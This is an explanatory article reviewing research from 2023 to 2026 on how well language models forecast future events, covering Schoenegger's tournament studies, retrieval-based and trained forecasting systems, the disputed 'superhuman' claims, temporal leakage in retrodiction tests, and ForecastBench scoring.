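# Philipp Schoenegger's research on forecasting with language models, and the debate over how well AI predicts

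## What did Schoenegger find when he tested language models as forecasters?

Philipp Schoenegger is a behavioural scientist who studies how well people and AI systems predict events. He did the research described here at the London School of Economics and has since moved to Microsoft AI, his affiliation in Schoenegger, Carlson and colleagues' *Verifiable Semantics for Agent-to-Agent Communication* (2026).

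Schoenegger studies forecasting with large language models, AI systems such as GPT-4 or Claude that learn from huge amounts of text and answer questions in words. Starting in 2023, he and his co-authors asked such models to estimate the probabilities of future news events. Those models are now old, and Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* is about people who claim to beat betting markets with newer ones. But the early studies still shape how researchers argue about AI forecasting.

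### How to score a forecast

In a forecasting tournament, people put probabilities on future events and earn prizes or reputation for accuracy once the outcomes are known. The website Metaculus hosts tournaments that anyone can enter. The psychologist Philip Tetlock, a co-author on several of Schoenegger's papers, used tournaments to find "superforecasters", people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts. But the usual benchmark is the crowd median, the middle forecast of everyone who answered a question. The median is more accurate than most individual forecasters because some people guess too high and others too low, so their errors partly cancel.

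Schoenegger measures accuracy with the Brier score. For a yes-or-no question, it is (p − o)², where p is the stated probability and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Someone who says 80% scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if the event happens and (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 if it does not. The final score is the average over all questions, and lower is better. Answering 50% to every question gives a score of 0.25, the no-information baseline.

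Squaring the error rewards honest forecasts. A forecaster who believes an event has probability q, and states p, expects a score of q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p², which is lowest when p = q. That lowest score is q(1 − q), so a forecaster who correctly gives events an 80% chance still averages 0.16. Even a perfect forecaster would therefore score worse on some sets of questions than on others, so scores from different sets are not directly comparable.

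Calibration only means that events happen about as often as a forecaster predicts, so events given a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time. A calibrated forecaster can still be useless. If 45% of the events on a list happen, someone who gives every event a 45% chance is perfectly calibrated but hasn't identified which events are more likely.

### GPT-4 in a 2023 tournament

Schoenegger and Park (2023), in *Large Language Model Prediction Capabilities*, wanted a test that a model could not pass by memorising the answers. A model that passes a chemistry exam may understand chemistry, or its training text may have contained the exam, and it is hard to tell which from the answers. Questions about future events avoid this problem because nobody knows the answers yet, so the training text cannot contain them.

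So they entered GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, in a Metaculus tournament that ran from July to October 2023 and drew 843 human participants. They used the 23 of its 51 questions that had yes-or-no answers, such as whether American car workers would strike and whether India's Chandrayaan-3 mission would land a rover on the Moon. They told GPT-4 to act as a superforecaster and consider base rates (how often similar things have happened before), gave it Metaculus's background text, and took one forecast per question. They compared each forecast with the human crowd's median at the end of the same day, so that people gained nothing from updating their forecasts over the following weeks. On some questions, the prompt also included the crowd's median.

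GPT-4's Brier score was 0.20 and the crowd's was 0.07. The crowd was closer to the truth on 18 of the 23 questions. It was on the right side of 50% for 22 of them, against 16 for GPT-4. If the model and the crowd were equally good, a difference this large would turn up about three times in a thousand (p = 0.003). GPT-4's advantage over the no-information baseline was not statistically significant (p = 0.23).

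Schoenegger and Park overstate that last result when they write that GPT-4 "did not even outperform" the baseline. GPT-4's score of 0.20 was better than the baseline's 0.25, but the data can't show that the difference was more than luck. With 23 questions and such scattered scores, the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 0.12 to 0.28, which is consistent with either a modestly useful forecaster or a useless one. The finding that GPT-4 did worse than the crowd is solid.

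Schoenegger and Park checked whether GPT-4 did badly because it cautiously kept its forecasts near the middle of the scale, and found no significant evidence of that. They thought a more likely cause was its lack of recent news, since GPT-4 knew nothing after its training ended beyond what the background text supplied. They also acknowledged that they had compared a single forecaster with a crowd. They argued that an AI system pursuing harmful goals over a long period has to foresee what will happen, so poor forecasting was some evidence that the danger was low for the moment. That argument would no longer hold if AI forecasting improved, and they recommended continued monitoring.

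### Twelve models against 925 people

Schoenegger, Tuminauskaite and colleagues (2024) next tested a crowd of models in *Wisdom of the Silicon Crowd*, collecting forecasts from twelve, including GPT-4, Claude 2, Llama 2 and several smaller systems from companies in six countries. The 31 yes-or-no questions came from another Metaculus tournament, which ran from October 2023 to January 2024 and in which 925 people made at least one forecast. The questions covered subjects as varied as the war in Gaza, the Booker Prize and air quality in Delhi.

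The researchers asked each model each question three times within 48 hours of the question opening, and took the median of all the answers. They called this LLM ensemble a "silicon crowd". It was simpler than the system Halawi and colleagues were building at the time, which used retrieval to search for news and give it to the model. Three of the twelve models in the silicon crowd could search the web on their own, but it is not clear that this helped. GPT-4 scored 0.16 with web access and 0.15 without it.

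The ensemble scored 0.20, significantly better than the no-information baseline (p = 0.026, or 0.039 after a correction for testing several hypotheses). The human crowd scored 0.19, which was not significantly different from the ensemble's score (p = 0.850).

The models leaned towards "yes". Their average forecast was 57%, but only 14 of the 31 events (45%) happened. Schoenegger and colleagues liken this to acquiescence bias, the tendency of some survey respondents to agree with any statement. The lean may be real, but the evidence for it is weaker than the reported p-value (below 0.001) suggests. The test statistic in the preprint, 86.20, comes from comparing the average with 0.5 instead of 50; the intended comparison gives about 11. That is still large, but it shows only that the forecasts averaged more than 50%. Whether they were too high depends on the 31 outcomes. If 57% had been right,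 about 18 of the events should have happened, give or take three, so 14 is only somewhat low.

Most of the models were poorly calibrated. To measure calibration, the researchers sorted each model's forecasts into bins by probability, squared the gap between each bin's average forecast and the share of its events that happened, and averaged the results, giving more weight to bins with more forecasts. A perfect score is zero. The ensemble scored 0.041 and GPT-4 scored 0.075. Falcon-180B was the best calibrated, at 0.027, though its Brier score of 0.21 was much worse than GPT-4's. These figures are rough because they are all based on the same 31 events.

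### What "rivals the human crowd" means

*Science Advances* published the paper with a subtitle claiming that the ensemble's predictions "rival human crowd accuracy".

The ensemble scored 0.20, the same as GPT-4 alone a few months earlier, which Schoenegger and Park had counted as a heavy defeat. The human crowd's score had worsened from 0.07 to 0.19. Because the questions were different, this does not show that people had become worse at forecasting or that the models had not improved. The autumn questions may have been harder. But the ensemble matched a crowd that was itself forecasting poorly. The crowd's published average and spread give its lead over answering 50% to every question a p-value of about 0.1, so it fails the test that the ensemble passed.

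The researchers recorded the crowd median at the end of the day on which a model answered, or at the end of the second day if the model had answered on the first. For 15 of the 31 questions, this was before Metaculus had shown forecasters what the rest of the crowd thought. The timing was reasonable because the models did not get to update their forecasts either. Still, a crowd improves as news arrives and more people join in. For the paper's second study, which showed human forecasts to two of the models, Schoenegger and colleagues used later medians that they describe as more accurate. The 925 forecasters also did not all answer every question. In the summer tournament, which had 843 participants, the typical question had 37 forecasters at the time of comparison.

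Pooling the twelve models' forecasts improved on the typical model, as the theory of crowds predicts, but not on the best one. The models averaged about 0.23 individually, and their median forecast scored 0.20. GPT-4 alone scored 0.15, ahead of both the ensemble and the human crowd, although the study had too few questions to show that either lead was more than luck. The ensemble was a good choice for someone who had no idea which model to trust, but in late 2023 most people would have guessed GPT-4.

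The choice of statistical test is another problem. The ensemble and the human crowd answered the same 31 questions, so the natural test is whether the differences between them on each question average zero. Schoenegger and colleagues instead used a test meant for two unrelated groups of 31. When the same questions are hard for both crowds, that test discards information and makes the result more uncertain than necessary. Under that test, the data are compatible with a true difference anywhere from about 0.07 in the ensemble's favour to about 0.09 in the human crowd's, so failing to find a difference is only weak evidence that the two are equally accurate.

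The researchers knew that failing to find a difference would not show that there was none, so they added an equivalence test, which checks whether a difference is small enough to ignore. They had not planned the test in advance, and they later corrected a coding error in it. The result depends on what counts as small, and they chose a conventional "medium" effect, which here came to 0.081 Brier points. They call these bounds "quite wide", and the bounds exceed the human crowd's entire advantage over answering 50% to every question, which was 0.06 points. By this standard, given enough questions, answering 50% every time would count as equivalent to the human crowd.

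The results support a more modest claim than the paper's title. On 31 questions, the combined forecasts of twelve models were more accurate than guessing, but the study was too small to show whether they were better or worse than a human crowd's forecasts from its first days. Even this was a new result in early 2024, and memory could not explain it because the answers did not yet exist when the models made their forecasts.

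### Better prompts did not help

Schoenegger, Jones and colleagues (2025) also tested whether the wording of a prompt could improve a model's forecasts. In *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities*, they tried 38 prompts on four models: GPT-4o, two versions of Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1. One prompt simply asked for a probability, and each of the other 37 added a single idea to that request. Some ideas came from research on human forecasters, such as starting from the historical frequency of similar events. Others were tricks that circulate among AI users, such as offering the model a tip or telling it that the user's career depended on the answer.

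The 100 questions came from ForecastBench, a running test of AI forecasters, and their answers became known in December 2024, months after the models' training data ended. That training cutoff guarded against memorised answers, whereas in 2023 the safeguard was to ask about events that had not yet happened.

In the main analysis, which accounted for differences among questions and models, no prompt significantly improved accuracy, and two made it worse. Telling the models to reason as Bayesians, by stating a prior probability and updating it on specific evidence, raised the Brier score by 0.030. Telling them to propose several answers, evaluate them and select the best raised it by 0.033. These increases are substantial, given that the models' average scores lay between 0.208 and 0.227. The Bayesian prompt also produced the boldest forecasts, which were on average 20 percentage points away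 from 50%, compared with 13 for the plain request. Boldness doesn't fully explain the loss of accuracy, because asking for step-by-step reasoning also made the models bolder but did no harm. Schoenegger and colleagues suspect that the models were imitating the form of Bayesian updating without doing the underlying reasoning.

A simpler analysis, which treated every forecast as a separate data point, found that three prompts did better, by 0.015 to 0.019. Two of these asked the model to consider base rates or frequencies, as human forecasters are also advised to do. But this analysis overstates how much independent evidence there is, and the gains did not carry over to a second round. In that round the researchers combined the promising prompts into longer ones, added others from AI companies and earlier papers, and included OpenAI's reasoning models o1 and o1-mini, which work through a problem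 before they answer. No prompt reliably improved the forecasts, and an elaborate one by superforecasters, which had the model work out odds under various conditions, made them significantly worse.

In his earlier studies, in 2023 and 2024, Schoenegger told the models to act as superforecasters. In the later study, the short version of that instruction changed the Brier score by 0.001 and the long version by 0.002. Poor wording is therefore unlikely to explain why GPT-4 lost, though the later study used different models, gave them no news and asked for an answer in one go.

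### Training on what happened

Changing the model itself worked better. In *LLMs Can Teach Themselves to Better Predict the Future*, Turtel, Franklin and Schoenegger (2025) took two small models, Phi-4 and a compact version of DeepSeek-R1, each with 14 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). They gave the models thousands of questions from Polymarket, a prediction market where people bet real money on events, along with news summaries. For each question, a model wrote out its reasoning and a forecast, then repeated this until it produced a different forecast. Once the outcome was known, the researchers ranked the closer forecast above the other (4% above 8%, for example, if the event did not happen). This meant no human had to write or grade any reasoning. They then trained the model on 9,427 such pairs with direct preference optimisation, which makes text like the preferred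 example more likely and text like the rejected one less likely.

On 2,300 later questions, training lowered Phi-4's Brier score from 0.221 to 0.200 and DeepSeek-R1's from 0.212 to 0.197, improvements of 10% and 7%. That put both level with the much larger GPT-4o, at 0.196. To check whether exposure to more news explained the gain, the researchers also trained copies of the models on the same text with the "better" label assigned at random. The random labels had no effect on DeepSeek-R1 but lowered Phi-4's score to 0.214, so about a third of Phi-4's gain did not come from learning which forecasts were good.

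A subtler problem is the risk of temporal leakage, in which information from after the forecast date reaches the model. All these questions were already settled when the models answered them, which makes the exercise a retrodiction, a test on past events that tries to hide what happened. Suppose a question asks whether something will happen by June. It can close in January only if the thing has happened, so its presence in a list of questions that closed in January hints at the answer. The researchers selected their questions by closing date and gathered the news as it stood two weeks before each one closed. They describe no step to remove the hint, and training on questions chosen the same way could even have taught a model to use it.

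In a follow-up paper, *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025), again including Schoenegger, identify this problem and take steps to prevent it. They kept only test questions whose original deadline had passed, picked a random forecast date from the period when each question was open, and used another AI model to look for news articles that revealed too much.

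They also changed the training so that the DeepSeek model forecast one question after another in chronological order, with the negative Brier score as its reward. A standard version of the algorithm rescales the rewards on each question to a common spread, which shrinks the penalty for a very bad forecast. Trained this way, the model became overconfident, with 39% of its forecasts below 10% or above 90%, many of them at exactly 0 or 1. Without the rescaling, the overconfidence went away, but the model sometimes produced gibberish or switched to Chinese mid-sentence. The researchers penalized both and added roughly 100,000 machine-generated training questions.

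On 1,265 test questions, the best version of the trained model, which pooled seven answers per question, scored 0.190. OpenAI's o1, a far larger model, scored 0.202. This time the researchers used a proper paired comparison, which found the difference significant. Some of the lead may come from pooling, since they don't mention pooling o1's answers. The trained model was also better calibrated than o1. Polymarket's prices, read as probabilities, scored 0.151, so the trained model trailed the market by more than three times as much as it led o1.

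Even so, the model made a simulated profit. The researchers simulated buying one share on every question, on whichever side the model's forecast implied was underpriced, with a cent added for costs. The model earned $52 on an outlay of $433, or about 12%, and o1 earned $39. A forecaster that is less accurate than the market overall can still profit by using information that the price does not reflect. Nearly all the profit came from questions on which the market was close to 50%. But every model in the simulation made a profit, including the one with no extra training, which is a reason for caution. Polymarket may be easy to beat, but the last quoted prices could also have been stale, or information from after the forecast date could have leaked in after all. The simulation cannot settle which explanation is right.

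Benjamin Turtel, Danny Franklin and a third co-author on the second paper work for Lightning Rod Labs, which benefits if the method looks good. The company's proprietary system produced the machine-generated questions, so outsiders cannot fully repeat the larger experiment without it. The version trained only on the 10,000 real Polymarket questions scored 0.199.

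## Did AI match or beat human forecasters in 2024?

In 2024, four groups of researchers described AI systems that they said could forecast about as well as people, or better. Two of these systems appeared in February, Schoenegger's silicon crowd and one from the University of California, Berkeley. In *Approaching Human-Level Forecasting with Language Models*, the Berkeley group, Halawi, Zhang and colleagues (2024), tested 14 models and found, as Schoenegger had with GPT-4, that they forecast badly when simply asked. To improve the forecasts, the group gave a model the news and trained it to reason about what it read, whereas Schoenegger asked more models.

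### A system that reads the news

The Berkeley system first uses two prompts to generate search queries. With one, a model writes queries about the question itself, and with the other, it splits the question into parts and writes queries for each. For an election, the direct queries find polls, while the sub-questions also bring in campaign finances and economic indicators. The system sends the queries to two news services, NewsCatcher and Google News, and limits the search to articles from before the date of the simulated forecast. GPT-3.5, a cheaper model, rates each article's relevance from its title and first 250 words, discards those with low ratings and summarises the rest. The 15 most relevant summaries go to the forecasting model.

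That model is GPT-4. Its prompt instructs it to restate the question, give reasons for and against, weigh them, and write down a first probability, in that order. It then has to check whether that probability is over- or underconfident, compare it with base rates, and adjust it.

The researchers trained a second copy of GPT-4 on successful forecasts. They ran the system on older questions, varying the articles, the prompts and the model, and collected 73,632 pieces of reasoning, each ending in a forecast. They kept only forecasts that had beaten the human crowd. Selecting forecasts this way favors overconfidence as well as skill. If an event happens, a forecast of 99% beats a crowd that said 80%, even if 80% was the sensible answer. So they threw out every forecast more than 15 percentage points from the crowd's, and trained the model to give the average of its own forecast and the crowd's.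 That left 13,253 examples, and they could afford to use only the latest 6,000.

For each question, the system collects three forecasts from the ordinary GPT-4 and three from the trained one. It combines them with a trimmed mean, an average that limits the influence of extreme values.

### Close to the crowd, and sometimes ahead

Halawi and colleagues tested the system on 914 yes-or-no questions from five forecasting sites, including Metaculus and Polymarket. All had opened after June 1, 2023, by which time the models' training data had supposedly ended. Because the questions had already been settled, the researchers had the system forecast as if from earlier dates. They chose up to five dates for each question, close together at first and then further apart. For a question open for 70 days, these would be roughly days 2, 5, 13, 30 and 69.

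They spaced these dates based on each question's official deadline rather than the day its answer became known. Otherwise, closely spaced dates would have given away the answer when a question ended early because the event had happened.

The system's Brier score was 0.179, and the crowd's was 0.149. The best plain model, GPT-4 with no news, scored 0.208. Always guessing 50% would score 0.25. GPT-4 alone closed about 40% of the gap between that score and the crowd's, and the full system closed about 70%. Most of the improvement came from the news. The system scored 0.186 without the trained model, and 0.206 without the trained model or the news.

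The abstract adds that "in some settings" the system surpasses the crowd. On a separate set of questions, the researchers had noticed that the system did relatively well when the crowd was unsure (between 30% and 70%), when the question had opened recently, and when it found at least five relevant articles. On the 22% of test forecasts that met all three conditions, the system scored 0.240 and the crowd scored 0.247.

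The system won only narrowly. Both scores are close to 0.25, so neither the system nor the crowd knew much about these questions. Halawi and colleagues put the lead at more than 1.5 standard errors, short of the usual threshold of about two, and they acknowledge that their standard errors are probably too small because the calculation treats repeated forecasts on the same question as independent. Identifying the questions on which the crowd is unsure also requires seeing the crowd's forecast, so the result supports using the system to assist a crowd more than to compete with one.

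The system helped a little when used to supplement the crowd's forecasts. Averaging the two, with four times as much weight on the crowd, improved the score from 0.149 for the crowd alone to 0.146.

### Settled questions or live ones

Halawi and colleagues tested their system on 914 questions that were already settled, so they did not have to wait for outcomes. Schoenegger's live tournament had only 31 questions, too few to detect a gap of 0.03 like the one Halawi's team measured.

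Schoenegger did not have to worry about memorised answers. *Forecasting with LLMs*, an April 2024 comparison of the two preprints, singles this out as an advantage. Halawi and colleagues had to check for memorisation. They asked their models about 20 major events from the summer of 2023, and the models either said they didn't know or made something up. GPT-4 answered correctly about all 20 events from the previous winter. These results are reassuring, though 20 questions can't rule out that the models knew about some smaller events.

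In the published version of their paper, Schoenegger and colleagues call this their main design trade-off. They preferred live questions because these let them compare the models with people forecasting at the same time, and let models with web access take part without finding the answers. They list the small sample as a substantial limitation.

### The "superhuman" bot

In September 2024, the Center for AI Safety, an American research non-profit, made the boldest claim. Phan, Zeng and colleagues (2024) announced a bot called FiveThirtyNine in *Superhuman Automated Forecasting*. The name plays on FiveThirtyEight, the site of the election forecaster Nate Silver, who had recently guessed that superhuman AI forecasting was 15 or 20 years away.

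FiveThirtyNine was much simpler than the Berkeley system. It consisted of GPT-4o, a search engine and a long prompt, with no extra training. The prompt told the model that it was superhuman at forecasting and instructed it to search for articles, summarise the facts, and list and rate reasons for and against. The model then corrected for the negativity and sensationalism of news coverage, proposed a probability, checked it for plausibility and gave a final figure.

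The test was another retrodiction, on 177 Metaculus questions. Phan and colleagues relied on GPT-4o's stated training cutoff of October 2023 and restricted the search to articles published before a given date. They reported that the bot was 87.7% accurate, plus or minus 1.4, and the Metaculus crowd 87.0%.

Accuracy usually means the share of questions on which a forecast falls on the right side of 50%. If that is the meaning here, the bot's lead is about one question out of 177. Accuracy also gives a forecast of 51% the same credit as one of 99%, so a forecaster can match the crowd's accuracy with far less informative forecasts. The announcement doesn't include Brier scores, which would have shown the difference.

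Phan and colleagues argued from this tie that the bot was superhuman, because crowds forecast better than almost any individual and the bot forecasts as well as a crowd. A Metaculus analysis cited by Halawi and colleagues supports the premise about crowds, since Metaculus's whole crowd did better than the combined forecasts of its 5, 10 or 30 best members. But few readers would take "superhuman" to mean "about as good as a group of humans". Phan and colleagues also concede in their announcement that the bot does poorly on very recent events, cannot reject a nonsensical question, and by default forecasts as if Joe Biden were still running for president.

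### Objections and replies

Critics first attacked the date filter. One took an example from the announcement, whether Israel would attack Iran before May 2024, and searched Google for articles on the subject from before October 2023. The top result was dated August 2022 but included updates from April 2024. The bot's defenders replied that its code also looked for the date of a page's last update. The bot also filtered out articles that obviously contained later information. Neither safeguard catches everything, since a page's stated dates can be wrong and later information is not always obvious.

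Halawi then ran the bot's code on 324 other questions that had opened after November 2023. The bot scored 0.195 and the crowd 0.141, where lower is better. He also found that GPT-4o could correctly name the person who had become Speaker of the US House of Representatives in late October 2023, the subject of one of the Metaculus questions. Halawi had a competing system and published these results as a short series of posts, so they deserve less weight than a full study. But his test also used questions whose outcomes were already known and the same search tool, so the bot lost clearly even though any leaked news would have helped it.

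Ordinary users found stranger errors. The bot gave Iran a 35% chance of having a nuclear weapon before 2030 but only a 30% chance before 2040, even though the second period includes the first. Two weeks before Jimmy Carter's hundredth birthday, it gave him a 35% chance of reaching it, even after the user told it the date and that Carter was alive. Traders on a prediction market put the chance at 95%, and Carter did reach 100. These errors make it harder to believe that the bot matched the Metaculus crowd, although a few odd answers don't show how accurate it was on average.

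The most systematic reply came from FutureSearch, a company that builds AI forecasting tools, in a September 2024 post called *Contra papers claiming superhuman AI forecasting*. The company disclosed at the start that it had an interest in the question, since much of its own work would be obsolete if a simple prompt around a language model could forecast at a superhuman level. The post criticises four papers, and some of its objections are stronger than others.

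FutureSearch added that the bot FiveThirtyNine beat the crowd only after the researchers adjusted its raw forecasts. A fair comparison would apply the same adjustment to the human forecasts.

The post also covers *Reasoning and Tools for Human-Level Forecasting* (2024), in which Elvis Hsieh, Preston Fu and Jonathan Chen reported human-level results from a small ensemble of models with access to search and other tools. They compared the models with human forecasts on Manifold, a site where people bet play money, using questions due to end within two weeks. FutureSearch suspected that few people had traded on many of these questions, which would make the benchmark weak. The models also made their forecasts later than the humans, and the study relied only on Google's date filter to exclude news published in between. In a published example, the system based its calculation on historical frequencies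 it had invented.

FutureSearch called the Berkeley paper by far the best of the four and objected mainly to its framing. Halawi and colleagues call 0.02 Brier points a "large margin" when a model beats the no-information baseline by that much, but they write that their own system "nears" the crowd when it trails by 0.03. This complaint about the wording is fair, but it doesn't affect the paper's numbers.

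Critics objected more harshly to the silicon crowd. Nine of its twelve models had no access to news, so the median forecast would usually miss recent developments, and FutureSearch thought it inconceivable that models could forecast well on most questions without basic information. This argument is weaker than it looks, because the models had Metaculus's background text, which was still current when they answered, and web access had not helped GPT-4.

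FutureSearch had a stronger objection to the equivalence test, which used a wide bound of 0.081 Brier points. FutureSearch pointed out that by that standard, the combined forecasts of superforecasters (0.146) would count as equivalent to those of all participants on the site Good Judgment Open (0.195), and Tetlock's best-known finding would disappear. But FutureSearch went too far in calling this standard incompatible with the paper's other main result, that the models beat the 50% baseline, because a difference can be real and still be smaller than the chosen bound.

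Lawrence Phillips and Peter Mühlbacher, two of the four people who wrote the post, had already helped find and correct a coding error in the test, and Schoenegger and colleagues thank them for this in the July 2024 version of their preprint. The version that *Science Advances* published that November is more careful than the preprint, though its subtitle still says "rival". Its discussion replaces the preprint's "on par with the human crowd" with "statistically indistinguishable", and adds that the test could not establish that the difference was small.

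FutureSearch also corrected itself. It withdrew a claim that Phan and colleagues had compared their bot with five randomly chosen human forecasts, after readers pointed out that it had misread the report. It changed another statement, which had said that the silicon crowd had no access to news.

A reader of the post objected that beating the crowd is an unfairly high bar for AI if the crowd is already better than almost any individual. FutureSearch replied that a few keen and able people forecast at roughly the crowd's level, and that the researchers had picked the comparison themselves.

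### How the future leaks into a test of the past

The date filter was one case of a wider problem. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) lists ways retrodiction can go wrong, some of which don't involve a faulty search engine.

Suppose a researcher in 2025 tests a model whose knowledge stops in 2021 by asking whether Queen Elizabeth II would live to be 100. The question is settled because she died in 2022. She would have turned 100 in April 2026, so nobody in 2025 could have known that the answer was "yes". If the researcher uses only settled questions, the answer must therefore be "no", and a forecaster that knows the date of the test can work this out without knowing anything about the Queen's health.

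The same logic can imply a "yes" answer. The Berkeley dataset includes a question on whether Sudan would have a civil war before 2036, which could have been settled by January 2024 only if the war had begun. Paleka and colleagues found that at least 3.8% of the dataset's questions were of this kind.

If the clue had let the system answer all of those questions perfectly, its average score on the others would have been 0.186 instead of 0.179, a small change compared with the 0.03 gap between the system and the crowd. Also, a model can use the clue only if it knows the question comes from a retrospective test or has learned the pattern in training.

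Leaks through search are harder to bound. Paleka and colleagues searched for "jan 6" with results limited to before 2020 and got pages about American politics, although the date had no special political meaning until the attack on the US Capitol in 2021. One page had the wrong date. Another, on how the Electoral College works, may well have been old, but the search engine ranked it highly because of what happened later. Checking publication dates can't remove that sort of hint. Deleting updated articles can also make a model look better than it is. If an article originally pointed towards the wrong answer, a forecaster at the time would have had to deal with it, but the model never sees it.

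A model may also know about events after its official training cutoff. When the researchers told GPT-4o that its knowledge ended in November 2023, a month later than its official cutoff, it described a meeting between Joe Biden and Xi Jinping on November 15. They don't call this proof, because newspapers had discussed the planned meeting in October and the model could have guessed the date.

Paleka and colleagues acknowledge that they have not shown that any published result would get worse without these flaws. Later work shows that the effect can be large. *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval* (2026) reports an audit of Google's date filter on 393 settled forecasting questions. For 71% of the questions, at least one page contained important information from after the cutoff date, and for 41%, a page gave away the answer. A model scored 0.24 with clean documents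 and 0.10 with badly leaking ones (lower is better), a difference large enough to make a forecaster barely better than chance appear to beat most crowds.

None of this affects Schoenegger's live questions, which had no outcomes yet to leak.

But Paleka and colleagues describe other problems that a live test does not solve. One is that a model can copy human forecasts. Schoenegger prompted the models to consider "other forecasts and predictions", and three of them could search the web. This probably mattered little, because Metaculus was still hiding the crowd's forecast on about half of the questions and the nine offline models would have diluted the effect of any copying. A more serious problem is that the questions were related. At least six of the 31 concerned Israel or the war in Gaza, including whether Hamas would lose control of the territory and whether a pause in the fighting would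 be extended. A forecaster with the right general view of the war would tend to do well on several of these, so the study provided even less independent evidence than 31 unrelated questions would have.

### What the 2024 results established

Leakage nearly always helps the AI, so it gives much more reason to doubt ties and wins than losses. The main result of Halawi and colleagues stands because it was a loss. On 914 questions, the best system anyone had carefully tested was still less accurate than the crowd. The benefit of reading the news is less certain, because some of the improvement from 0.206 to 0.186 could have come from articles containing later information. News services with reliable dates should leak less than a general web search, but one of the two services used was Google's.

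Leakage could explain FiveThirtyNine's tie with the crowd, and the bot did not match the crowd when Halawi retested it. Its score of 0.195 in the retest was still well ahead of the no-information baseline, so a prompt and a search engine may have been enough to make GPT-4o a useful forecaster, though they did not make it superhuman. Hsieh, Fu and Chen also reported a tie, but their test was open to leakage too and used an easier human benchmark. Of the four tests, only Schoenegger's ruled out leakage by design, and it was too small to distinguish a tie from a modest win or loss.

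Nobody showed in 2024 that AI could match a good human crowd. FutureSearch estimated that the best systems could beat average and perhaps experienced forecasters, but were very unlikely to be close to the crowd or to the top 2% of Metaculus users. The estimate rested partly on the company's unpublished tests, though it fits the Berkeley results. It was soon out of date. Lu (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters*, found newer models apparently ahead of the Metaculus crowd but still behind experts. The Forecasting Research Institute later reported in *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* that the best models were just 0.017 Brier points behind superforecasters.

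## How good are AI forecasters now, and what does that measure?

Tests on past events can leak the answers, and live tournaments are usually too small to support firm conclusions. The Forecasting Research Institute tried to avoid both problems with a benchmark that poses hundreds of new questions about future events every two weeks. Karger, Chen and colleagues, including Tetlock and Halawi, introduced it in *ForecastBench* (2024). Most claims that AI forecasts as well as the best people now rest partly on the benchmark's leaderboard.

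### Questions nobody can look up

Software adds new questions to ForecastBench every night. Some are market questions, taken from forecasting sites such as Polymarket and Metaculus. The rest are dataset questions, which the software creates by filling in templates with public statistics. One asked whether the Philippines would have more riots than usual over a given month, and another asked whether the swimmer Summer McIntosh would still hold a world record. For each dataset question, forecasters give probabilities for up to eight dates, from a week to ten years ahead.

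In July 2024 the researchers put 200 of the questions to 500 members of the public, recruited online, and 39 superforecasters. Each member of the public answered 20 questions in about an hour. The superforecasters had nine days, and they forecast alone before reading and discussing one another's reasoning. The researchers used each group's median forecast.

The superforecasters had a Brier score of 0.096, the public 0.121, and the best model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 0.122. The superforecasters' lead over the model was statistically significant (p < 0.001). The model did about as well as the public, but its prompt included the market's forecast on market questions. The best model without those forecasts scored 0.136. Many market questions were still open when the researchers calculated these scores, so they scored forecasts on those questions against the market's latest price instead of the outcome,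 which favors a model that was given an earlier price.

### Ranking forecasters who answered different questions

The superforecasters answered their questions once, in 2024, while new models keep answering new ones. Raw Brier scores can't compare them, because one set of questions may be harder. In October 2025, Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger therefore announced a new scoring method in *How well can large language models predict the future?* It subtracts each question's difficulty, d, from the forecaster's Brier score on that question, b, and averages the result:

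adjusted score = average of (b − d)

For a market question, the difficulty is the market's Brier score, d = (m − o)², where m is the market price on the day forecasts were due and o is the outcome. If a forecaster gives an event an 80% chance and it happens, the forecaster's Brier score, b, is 0.04. If the market price was 60%, d is 0.16 and the adjusted score, b − d, is −0.12, which is very good. If the market price was 95%, d is 0.0025 and the same forecast scores +0.0375, which is worse than the market.

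Dataset questions have no market price, so the institute estimates their difficulty from all forecasters' scores on them. It fits b = a + d + error to all the forecasts at once, where b is a forecast's score, a is a value for each forecaster, and d is the difficulty of each question. This makes it possible to compare forecasters who answered different questions. If an older model scored 0.14 on the 2024 questions and 0.18 on a later set, the later set looks 0.04 harder, and the institute adjusts for that when it scores a new model that answered only the later set.

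The weakness of this comparison is that it overrates the newer model if the older one did worse because its knowledge was out of date. The effect is probably small, because the benchmark drops models from the calculation a year after their training data ends, and its dataset prompts give the current value of whatever the question is about. But the bias favours AI over the superforecasters, and it could accumulate as the chain of models gets longer.

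The leaderboard now shows a "Brier Index", which the Forecasting Research Institute's *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret* introduced. Perfect forecasts score 100 and constant guesses of 50% score 50. Dominus (2026), a forum writer who worked through the benchmark's public code in *The Copier Line*, gives the formula as 100 × (1 − √(adjusted score + C)), where C is the average difficulty of all the questions. In August 2026 the superforecasters' adjusted score on market questions was −0.0173 and C was 0.0769, for an index of 75.6, down from 80.3 in April. Their forecasts had not changed, but harder questions had joined the pool and raised C. Index values from different months therefore can't be compared.

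### Drawing level

Under the new scoring, where lower is better, superforecasters led the October 2025 table with a score of 0.081. The best model, GPT-4.5, scored 0.101, and the public's median forecast had fallen from second place to twenty-second. Bastani and colleagues extended the trend in a straight line and projected that models would match superforecasters in November 2026, with a 95% interval from December 2025 to January 2028.

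In November 2025, Alur, Stadie and colleagues at the investment firm Bridgewater reported in *AIA Forecaster* that their system's results on ForecastBench were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters'. Several agents research a question independently, each choosing its next search based on what it has just read. A supervisor model then looks for disagreements among them and runs more searches to resolve them. Finally, a statistical adjustment moves the probability away from 50%, because language models tend to give probabilities too close to the middle, such as 60% when 85% would be right.

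The researchers also tested the system on 1,610 harder questions from busy prediction markets, where it was slightly less accurate than the market price. Averaging its forecasts with the price was more accurate than using the price alone, so the forecasts contained information that the price did not. Most of these tests used questions that had already been resolved, so the answers could have leaked to the system. The team built a tool to detect leaks and ran a smaller test on live markets, where the system's accuracy was also close to that of the market price.

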